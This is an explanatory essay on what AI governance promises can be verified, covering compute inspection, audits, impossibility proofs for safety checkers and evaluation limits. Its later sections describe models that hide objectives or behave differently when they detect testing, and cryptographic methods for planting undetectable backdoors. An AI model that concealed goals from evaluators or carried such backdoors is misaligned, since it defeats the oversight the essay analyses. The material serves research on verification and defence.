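# What AI Governance Proposals Can and Cannot Verify, and How Adversarial Review Tests Them

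## What governance proposals promise, and what it takes to verify a promise

In AI verification, one party checks another's claims about how companies and states build and use AI systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the check must not expose the developer's secrets or weaken the system's security, a condition that causes much of the difficulty. Governments and companies already rely on the idea of verification. In December 2026 the White House said that leading AI developers would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that developers can work under constraints that outsiders verify and audit, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,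 2026) explores how far the two countries could cooperate on such checks.

Three examples show the range of promises in governance proposals. A state that has signed a treaty promises that nobody on its territory did an undeclared training run, which is the computation that produces a model, often over months and on thousands of chips. A developer promises that its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues and conceals from its testers. A company promises that it followed its own published safety policy. Each promise claims that something is absent, whether a run, an objective or a departure from the policy. An inspector cannot photograph an absence the way they could photograph a data centre.

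### Compute, models, organisations

Most treaty proposals check compute, the chips and chip time used to train and run AI models. Chips are physical, countable and hard to make; by the UN board's figure, one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between declared compute, whose use the owner has reported, and undeclared compute. The promise about training runs depends on four checks. For declared compute, an inspector has to confirm that the reported work took place and that it met the rules. For undeclared compute, the inspector has to confirm that known data centres did nothing beyond what they reported and that no hidden data centres exist.

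Hidden data centres are the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals and found that most attention went to keeping monitored chips within the rules, and less to tracking new chips or finding concealed ones. They expect the search for concealed chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other building. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and covering only large sites, had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government with spies and satellites would do better.

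Much of the proposed equipment does not exist yet either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches it surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, though inspectors with physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed about whether verification could be built into chips, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

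Verifying the promise about hidden objectives requires checking the model, and what a tester can check depends on their access. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that tests of behaviour can show that a model has some capability, or put bounds on its bias. They deny that such tests can show the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that suppresses its goal during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They use the term "fragile assurance" for a claim that goes beyond its evidence or that no independent party can reproduce, though such a claim may still be true. They do not think that looking inside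 the model settles the question today either, because the methods for interpreting its internals are immature.

Checks on organisations are closer to ordinary auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, mostly through black-box access, and rely on the company's own statements for much of the rest. The next level takes months or longer and adds internal records, partial access to the model's internals and interviews across the company. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The upper two levels are meant to detect deception, but neither was feasible as of January 2026.

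An official mandate does not make up for poor access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a grade of zero to a regulator-appointed auditor who runs the company's own model on the company's own logs. A careful audit can also mislead if it examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a clean finding on a flagship product can be correct while a riskier model runs unexamined inside the company.

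### A hundred sealed crates

The vocabulary of verification comes largely from computer security. Suppose, for example, that a company stores 100 sealed crates in a warehouse and declares that none contains AI chips. The company is the prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and an inspector is the verifier, the party that checks. The inspector opens crates chosen at random. If five crates contain chips and the inspector opens ten, the chance of missing all five is 58%. The inspector would have to open 45 crates to reduce that chance below 5%, to 4.6%.

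A check is sound if it never passes a violator, and complete if it never fails a compliant party. Opening all 100 crates would be sound. Opening 45 leaves a 4.6% chance of passing a violator, and most real checks have some error rate like this. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier who accepts 90% confidence.

Completeness is easy to achieve when an inspector can open the crates, since an inspector who sees office equipment will not mistake it for AI chips. It is harder when the company has trade secrets in the crates and allows only a scanner. If the scanner raises a false alarm on one innocent crate in a hundred, an honest company that submits to 45 independent scans has a 36% chance of at least one false accusation.

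The 4.6% also depends on a threat model, a description of who might cheat and with what resources and access. It holds if the company cannot learn the draw in advance, cannot swap crates afterwards and has no second warehouse. A second warehouse makes the figure worthless, even if the inspector did everything right. The chance of escape also depends on the size of the violation. A company that uses a single crate escapes a 45-crate inspection 55% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to treaties, which is one reason Baker and colleagues consider only activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely cheats are well-resourced states, which are much harder to guard against than a company with a deadline.

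### Writing the promise out

A guarantee is a claim that holds under stated assumptions, against a stated adversary, with a stated chance of error. It must also state what access the verifier gets, since the rest depends on it. In the warehouse example, suppose the inspector can open 45 of the 100 crates, chosen at random after the company has sealed them, and there is no other storage site. The guarantee is then that a company hiding chips in five or more crates passes with a probability of at most 4.6%. Software engineers have long written similar "assurance cases". *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* requires each claim to be one that a reader can evaluate as true or false, and allows the argument for it to include conditions and assumptions.

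Some AI work states its limits explicitly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for recording the traffic of a declared data centre, makes no claim about undeclared chips or about whether the declared work was allowed. Company policies are seldom so exact, and in February 2026 this led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's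 wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only where high cyber risk went together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it believed the model lacked.

Therefore, no one can yet check the claim "OpenAI follows its safety framework." Under OpenAI's interpretation, the full claim might read as follows:

| Part | The promise in full |
|---|---|
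| Claim | OpenAI releases no model that it rates "high" for cybersecurity without the listed safeguards, unless the model scores below a fixed mark on a named test of long-range autonomy. |
| Assumptions | The rating and the test come before the release, and the model under test is the one that customers get. |
| Adversary | A company in a hurry, which may pick flattering tests and read its own rules generously, but does not forge records. |
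| Access | An outside auditor sees the raw results, the safeguard settings and the release decision, and can repeat the test. |
| Error | At most 5 in 100 models that have long-range autonomy score below the mark; at most 10 in 100 that lack it score above. |

The numbers in the last row are invented, and probably no one could supply real ones, because OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. In the Midas Project's reading, the claim ends at the word "safeguards". An auditor with the same access could verify that shorter claim by checking whether the safeguards were on. The dispute over wording was therefore also about whether the promise could be verified with the methods available at the time.

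### Three ways for a rule to fail

A rule can fail because someone breaks it undetected. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible violator looks for the weakest part of the system, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. If a treaty body would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres and 20% of those in hidden ones, its overall chance of catching a violation is about 20%, and better equipment in the declared centres would not raise that chance.

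A rule can also fail when everyone complies, because it doesn't address the danger. Baker and colleagues distinguish this problem from verification, since an inspector may establish beyond doubt that training a model took fewer than some number of operations, yet the model may still be dangerous. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed limit on computation permits increasingly capable models. Safety policies have a similar problem. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum requirement as little more than adopting a voluntary plan of one's choice and being honest about it. A company with an undemanding plan could pass every audit of it.

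A violation can also be detected and still go unpunished. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection alone will not deter a state, which must also fear consequences that outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, found that treaties had acquired inspectorates and sanctions that Iklé had not foreseen, but that states were reluctant to act on violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Evidence from a single accuser also persuaded few. In the OpenAI case, outsiders could not tell whether enforcement had failed in this way, because the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

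### Proofs, secrets and attacks

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a defined kind can give a defined guarantee, so its scope depends on both definitions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case once the cases become complex enough. The verifier is therefore incomplete, but it might still never pass a violator. The proof also doesn't rule out a single case coming with its own certificate of compliance. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes the corresponding point about programs. No algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether they obey a given policy, and better tools will not change that, but a designer may be able to make the question decidable by restricting what the programs can express. What "impossible" means in a policy debate therefore depends on which methods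 the proof covered.

Confidential evidence supports a public claim, but the public, and sometimes the reviewer, may not see all of it. Brundage and colleagues mention good reasons for withholding evidence, such as protecting trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the tension between providing enough evidence and keeping it confidential as the central technical difficulty of verification. Cryptography partly eases this tension. A company can use a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record in advance without revealing it, to show later that it has not rewritten its logs, but this does not show that the logs were true to begin with. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for signed records of AI decisions, lists as a limitation that whoever holds the key can put a valid signature on a false report. The public must still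 trust the reviewer's access, skill and independence.

Adversarial review is an organised attempt to make a claimed guarantee fail, on paper or in practice, and the people who do it are a red team. On paper, they look for an assumption that a cheat could break. *CANONIC* (2026), a system that checks governance documents much as a compiler checks code, gives a small example by criticising one of its own checks. The check confirms that a document defines all its terms, and it assumes that a defined term has a meaning. An adversary who knows the rules can pass it with empty definitions. The same people wrote the checks, supplied the evidence and looked for the flaw, which *CANONIC* calls the weakest possible adversary model. Much of the hardware in treaty proposals has not yet faced even this weak a test in practice. Baker and colleagues note that many of the technologies they describe still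 need to be built or stress-tested.

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. As Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. One success within the stated threat model refutes a guarantee that allowed for none. A failure shows only that these attackers, with this much time and access, did not get in. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not make it a good password. The inspector in the warehouse could turn 45 innocent crates into a figure of 4.6% only because the draw was random and the number of crates was known. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from, so even a thousand failed attempts do not give an error rate for the attacks that nobody tried.

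A successful attack does not necessarily disprove a security guarantee, because the attack may fall outside what the guarantee covers. When the US standards agency NIST held an open competition for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate, DFC, came with "provable" security. According to the *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, the proofs covered some forms of attack under one mathematical model, and critics then applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of the cipher. The proofs remained correct, but these attacks undermined the assumption that they covered the attacks that mattered. DFC's designers conceded that provable security was no panacea "outside its domain of applicability".

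Herley also concludes that if designers wrongly assume attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will eventually correct them. But if they wrongly assume attackers can do something and build a defence against it, no observation will ever reveal that the defence was unnecessary. This is awkward for anyone designing an inspection system, because designers can add a safeguard for each new suspicion but never learn from experience that one can be removed.

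## Theory: proofs that no general safety checker exists

Suppose an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this example to explain why no gatekeeper can judge every program correctly. The proof is a reduction showing that a perfect gatekeeper could be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

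The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a tester that always got this right. They could then write a new program that reads another program's code and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. The new program runs forever if the tester returns "stops", and stops if it returns "runs forever". When the new program is given its own code, the tester is wrong whichever answer it returns, so no such tester can exist.

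The halting problem can be turned into a question about safety. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w inside a sealed simulation, where M can't affect the outside world, and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if M stops, and never reaches that step if M runs forever. A gatekeeper that could always determine whether a program will open the safe could therefore determine whether M stops on w, for every M and w, which Turing proved impossible. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

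As with Herley's security claims, running a program can confirm a violation but not, in general, compliance. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program complies only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying its few lines of code would require proving the conjecture, which nobody had done when the paper appeared. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, the gatekeeper cannot even confirm every violation, because a program that will never answer looks the same as a slow one.

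Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to whether code trains a model or only runs one, if the answer depends only on the code's behaviour. It doesn't apply to a limit on the code's length, because length depends on how the code is written.

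Both theorems apply only to methods that must work for all programs. Proving that a particular program is safe is still possible, and often easy. For example, a program with no instruction for opening the safe cannot open it.

### Finite, but too large to search

The theorems also assume that programs have no limit on running time or memory, but real AI models do. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads) and 1,000 input positions has 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible inputs. If its running time is also limited, a checker could in principle run the model on every input and observe the results, so the question is decidable. But a computer that had tried 10^18 inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

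Checking a program by reading its code can be faster than running it, but not for every program. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If programs may run for T steps, a checker that finishes well before T leaves this program enough time to contradict the verdict. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about T steps, as long as running the program. In simulations with eight checkers, each tested on a program written to defeat it, only the checker that used the whole time limit was right.

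Random programs were much easier to check. In a sample of 2.2 million, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every violation that the simulation could identify. The impossibility result matters most when the threat model includes someone who writes programs to defeat the checker.

Neural networks have more structure than arbitrary programs, but checking them can also be hard. Many contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). For any one pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a checker can quickly find out whether any input that produces that pattern breaks a simple rule, such as a ceiling on one output. However, 300 units can have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

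Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input makes a neural network break a given rule is NP-complete (recounted in Agarwal, 2026, *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*). A rule-breaking input is easy to confirm once found, but a method that could always determine quickly whether one exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and existing tools can handle networks of moderate size.

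### Sound, general and fast

Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues the intended objectives, can be sound, general and tractable at once. A general procedure is complete, and its certificates hold for all possible inputs. A tractable procedure's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

According to Agarwal, a verifier can have any two of soundness, generality and speed by giving up the third. Checking every on-off pattern of a ReLU network is sound and general, but too slow. Checking networks of a fixed size over a bounded range of inputs can be sound and fast, but gives no assurance outside that range. A model trained to predict human approval can quickly score any system, but it may give a high score to a misaligned one.

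Agarwal offers three arguments for the impossibility, but the NP-completeness result is enough on its own under the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast general method.

Another argument is that two networks can behave identically on every input even though only one is aligned. This contradicts the theorem's condition that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The evidence cited for the argument concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, so they do not behave identically on every input.

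The remaining argument assumes that a fast verifier can examine a system only by trying a limited number of inputs, so it could miss a difference on an input it never tried. This fairly describes black-box testing, but a verifier with white-box access can sometimes do better. For example, if all the weights leading to a network's output are zero, the verifier can determine from the weights alone that the output never changes.

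The impossibility result therefore holds, but only for a single procedure that must handle every network and every input. A regulator could give up that generality and certify only systems designed to be easy to check. A more awkward problem for governance, which Agarwal also raises, is that nobody has a formal definition of alignment, so even a perfect verifier would have nothing to check a system against.

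### Can guardrails be complete?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of NIST makes the stronger claim that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that block unacceptable requests to an AI system. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent set of mechanical rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

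In the proof, a guardrail is a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. Each statement has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for all but finitely many of the prompts.

A program can search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement about some x, and then print x. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it printed an x, it would be a program shorter than n bits that outputs x, and the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. So the checker never accepts any of these statements, although nearly all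 of them are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrail does not follow from the proof. The proof shows that a checker cannot establish a certain truth about how long a program must be to print the prompt, but identifying a harmful prompt does not depend on that truth. The proof also assumes that harmful prompts can be recognised, which the conclusion denies, because its search program must have a way of recognising forbidden prompts to go through them one by one. Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, but these accept prompts only up to a fixed length, so a table of every possible prompt with the correct verdict would be a perfect guardrail, though far too large to build.

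The paper's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks and to update the guardrails. Experience supports this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites recent tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Pérez-Acle proves an incompleteness result about safety. Any sound set of rules for certifying programs fails to certify some safe program. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would open the safe, and the rules would be unsound. So the rules never certify it, and it never opens the safe. It only needs to be slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. But a gatekeeper loses little by refusing it, because nobody needs a program that only looks for its own certificate.

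### Proofs about highly capable AI

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five mathematical barriers to safe AI and concludes that a "safety-critical AI system" is logically impossible. Yao assumes that society will demand ever lower error rates, perhaps one in a billion, as AI becomes able to do more harm, and argues that nobody can verify such low rates in complex systems.

The proof builds an AI system from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, so that the system is safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that an NP-complete problem has no solution. But the proof applies only to error tolerances stricter than 1 in 2^m, which is the system's error rate if the formula fails for a single combination. Yao expects society to demand a tolerance of one in a billion, which is stricter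 than 1 in 2^m only if m is below 30. A system that small has at most 537 million inputs, so a computer can try them all. For larger systems, the proof does not cover that tolerance.

Another of the five proofs contains an error. It is meant to show that safe systems take up no volume in the space of possible networks, so a random search would never find one. Yao defines a safe network as one that keeps at least a certain distance from danger, and notes that this distance changes continuously with the network's weights. A network that exceeds this minimum therefore stays safe when its weights change slightly, so it is surrounded by a region of safe networks, and that region has volume. In Yao's own experiment, which used a looser standard, 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. The argument that training will almost never arrive at a safe system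 relies on the same mistaken step.

Two simpler points still hold. It takes more than a million cases to learn from experience about a disaster that happens once in a million. And for any finite set of tests, some possible system passes them all but fails on an input outside the set. A developer could exploit this gap by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It also addresses the objection that real machines are finite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps not in feasible time, but proves that no single algorithm can do this for every finite system.

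That proof uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also depends on the halting problem. A logician can write a sentence that describes a machine's run, from start to stop, on a grid of times and memory cells. A finite grid can fit this description only if the machine stops.

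In this argument, certifying all finite systems matters because a system that rewrites itself might become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification leaves safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

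This claim is too strong, because a question that no algorithm can settle for all programs may still be easy to settle for one of them. For example, suppose a program's first version prints 1, its second prints 2, and so on. The program never stops changing, but it is easy to see that no version will open the safe.

If a system starts acting as soon as it has rewritten itself, it acts without a certificate until inspectors finish checking the new version. A rule could require the new version to wait for that check. Inspectors would then check one version at a time and wouldn't need to certify all finite systems at once.

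### Working within the limits

Software engineers have long worked within these limits by using checkers with weaker guarantees. One option is a checker that is sound but not complete, meaning that it never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones. For example, the eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe.

How well a safety check works depends on the programs and on the check. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, sound methods reached a safety verdict on 98.2% of 483,641 short programs and were never wrong. A cruder rule, which rejected any machine with a forbidden act anywhere in its design, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five.

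Another option is to narrow the claim. The Ethereum network limits the computation each transaction may use, so a checker only has to consider what happens within that limit. A claim can also allow for some failures. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from those a system will receive in use, and none causes a failure. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such inputs would cause one. That figure no longer holds if users or attackers start sending different kinds of input.

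Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules that require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. An inspector can confirm this from a finite record, but cannot in general confirm that a program never does something or that it always eventually does it.

A designer can also restrict the programs. *The Two Boundaries*, by Alan McCann of the software company Mashin, proposes letting programs compute anything but not act directly on the outside world. A program that needs to send an email or query a database issues a request in a standard format. A gate checks the request against the program's permissions, then carries it out or refuses it. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check, because the gate only has to decide whether the request has the right permission, not predict what the program will do.

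### A checked proof and an unchecked system

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) supports the design with 454 theorems, computer-checked using the proof assistant Rocq. The main safety theorem proves that, in the formal model, a program that can act only by issuing requests cannot affect the outside world before a governance check, even if the program runs forever.

Computer checking removes doubt about whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but a reader still has to examine the definitions. The formal definition of "safe" here is weaker than the word suggests, because any governance check switches permission on, whatever its result, and nothing switches it off again. A program that made one check, ignored the answer and then acted freely would count as safe. The main theorem alone therefore does not establish that every action has passed its checks.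 McCann's gate is stricter than the definition. It runs four checks before carrying out each request and blocks the program if one fails. A separate theorem covers refused requests.

The theorems also describe a model, so their guarantee extends to a real system only if the system matches that model. McCann explicitly assumes that the software implements the gate as specified, that no effect bypasses the gate through a side channel, a hardware fault or a compromised machine, and that programs cannot act directly. McCann's *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier design relied on code analysis to prevent direct action, and that this analysis catches known patterns but could miss an unknown kind of bypass. The newer design runs programs in an environment where they have no direct means of acting, and it uses signed certificates to show which code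 is running.

To compare the software with the model, McCann generated random requests and looked for disagreements. The 188th request exposed a bug. One of the software's internal lists lacked a permission, so the software refused a command that the specification allowed. After the correction, more than 70,000 random tests found no disagreement. This bug made the system too strict, but ordinary testing had missed it. A bug that made the system too lenient could have broken the guarantee while every theorem remained correct. What the tests covered is also unclear, because the paper's abstract describes tests of the running system, while its conclusion describes tests of a separate reference program.

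Software that matches the model perfectly can still have bad permissions. *The Two Boundaries* concedes that a system of this kind will faithfully enforce a bad policy. For example, if the gate checked only whether an agent had permission to browse the web, the agent could leak private data through a permitted request. Most existing agent software also mixes computing with acting, so developers would have to rebuild it. An outside inspector would then need to confirm that the company runs all its agents through the gate, but would not see any that it runs elsewhere.

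## Theory: proofs that safe and unsafe systems can look alike

Proofs based on the halting problem show that no checker can judge every program, but an inspector usually has to judge only one system. Another kind of impossibility proof applies even in that case. It works by describing two systems, one compliant and one not, that give the inspector the same evidence.

Suppose the inspector in the warehouse may weigh the crates but not open them, and a crate of AI chips weighs the same as a crate of printers. Any rule based on weight must treat the two crates alike. If it rejects the chips 95% of the time, it also rejects the printers 95% of the time. No such rule can be both sound and complete, however much computing power the inspector has.

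However, an X-ray scanner might tell the crates apart, so this kind of proof rules out a guarantee only for a given level of access. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), which analyses these limits for AI evaluations, offers two remedies. The evaluator can observe the system in finer detail or add a source of information the system does not control.

### What a clean test record shows

A model that never fails and a model that rarely fails can both pass every test. If a tester draws inputs at random from real use, a model that fails with probability p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n clean tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is why 3,000 clean tests gave a bound of one in a thousand.

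After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures if people use the model a billion times. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses, or 100,000 times in a billion, would pass all 10,000 tests 37% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1,000 failures in a billion uses, the tester would need three million clean tests.

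Even this bound assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input has a certain feature, which appears in one test in 100,000 but in half of all real uses. There is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 tests includes the feature. In that case, the tester would report a failure rate below 0.03%, but the model would fail 500 million times in a billion uses.

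*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that no statistical method can fix this. If a safe model behaves identically to the model above whenever the feature is absent, any estimate of the real failure rate based on those 10,000 tests will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of the two. The feature may be an ordinary condition, such as snow for a self-driving car that rarely met it in testing but is then used in a snowy region. It may also be a clue that distinguishes a test from real use, and Srivastava cites evidence that language models can notice such clues.

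Testers who choose their own questions can try to imitate real use. But if the trigger is a random one-millionth of all possible inputs, 10,000 questions have at most a 1% chance of hitting it, however the testers choose them. Ordinary users would hit it just as rarely, so such a trigger does serious harm only if somebody knows it and uses it deliberately.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key guarantee approval by altering an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to borrowers, while the bank's own tests would still show that the model is accurate.

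If the bank has only black-box access, the company can do this to any model by using a digital signature, a cryptographic technique that confirms who sent a message. The backdoored model checks small details of the application for a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof therefore assumes only that the signature scheme is secure.

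An auditor who could read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two constructions that remain undetectable even to an auditor who sees all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. To tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. One construction relies on the same family of problems as encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

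Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that these white-box results cover only networks with one hidden layer, and that in one of the two constructions an outsider without the key can do better than the key holder. Their own construction covers deep networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect the backdoor. But it requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, and it restricts the later layers.

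The auditor's advantage is the largest difference any test can achieve between its chance of flagging a backdoored model and its chance of flagging an honest one. In this construction, the advantage shrinks only with the square root of the compression. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first layer would have to compress its input 10,000-fold to limit the advantage to 1%. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to some language models. Their method requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

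Both the honest and the backdoored networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study have a weakness in that they contain pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Nobody can find these pairs efficiently. A dishonest trainer, however, picks the random weights in a way that reveals how to construct them. Reading the weights does not expose this violation because it lies in what the trainer knows.

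Access to the training process can make checking possible again. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. The company would then have to prove that it used them in the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The method also suits only a company that supplies just computing power. If the company designs the training too, as AI developers do, the bank has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

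Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program for adding and subtracting that is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly right, even if the program gets x + y itself wrong. The method works only for tasks whose correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear formula, so it does not work for a chatbot's answers.

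Some attackers have much less power than the company in the bank example. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Because the model has to learn the rule through training, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

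Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, so the result does not show that an auditor could discover a backdoor without them. It also offers little help to a regulator who suspects the developer, because a developer controls the weights and random numbers as well as the data.

### Proving that a model has forgotten

Privacy law can require a company to delete a person's data, including from models trained on it. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but this is expensive, so a company has a reason to pretend it has done so. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an outsider cannot tell from the finished model, or even from a complete log of its training, whether the company removed the data.

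Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. The log records each batch and the weights before and after, so a verifier can recompute any step. Because different hardware rounds numbers differently, the verifier has to accept small discrepancies.

The weakness is that large batches have similar averages. If the changes from individual examples have variance σ², the chance that the average of b random examples lies more than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, that is 1%, so two such batches agree to within 0.2 at least 98% of the time. A company can therefore replace a batch that includes the person's data with one that does not, leave the model unchanged, and submit a log that passes. Thudi and colleagues prove that such forgeries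 exist for any tolerance above zero if the company can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data.

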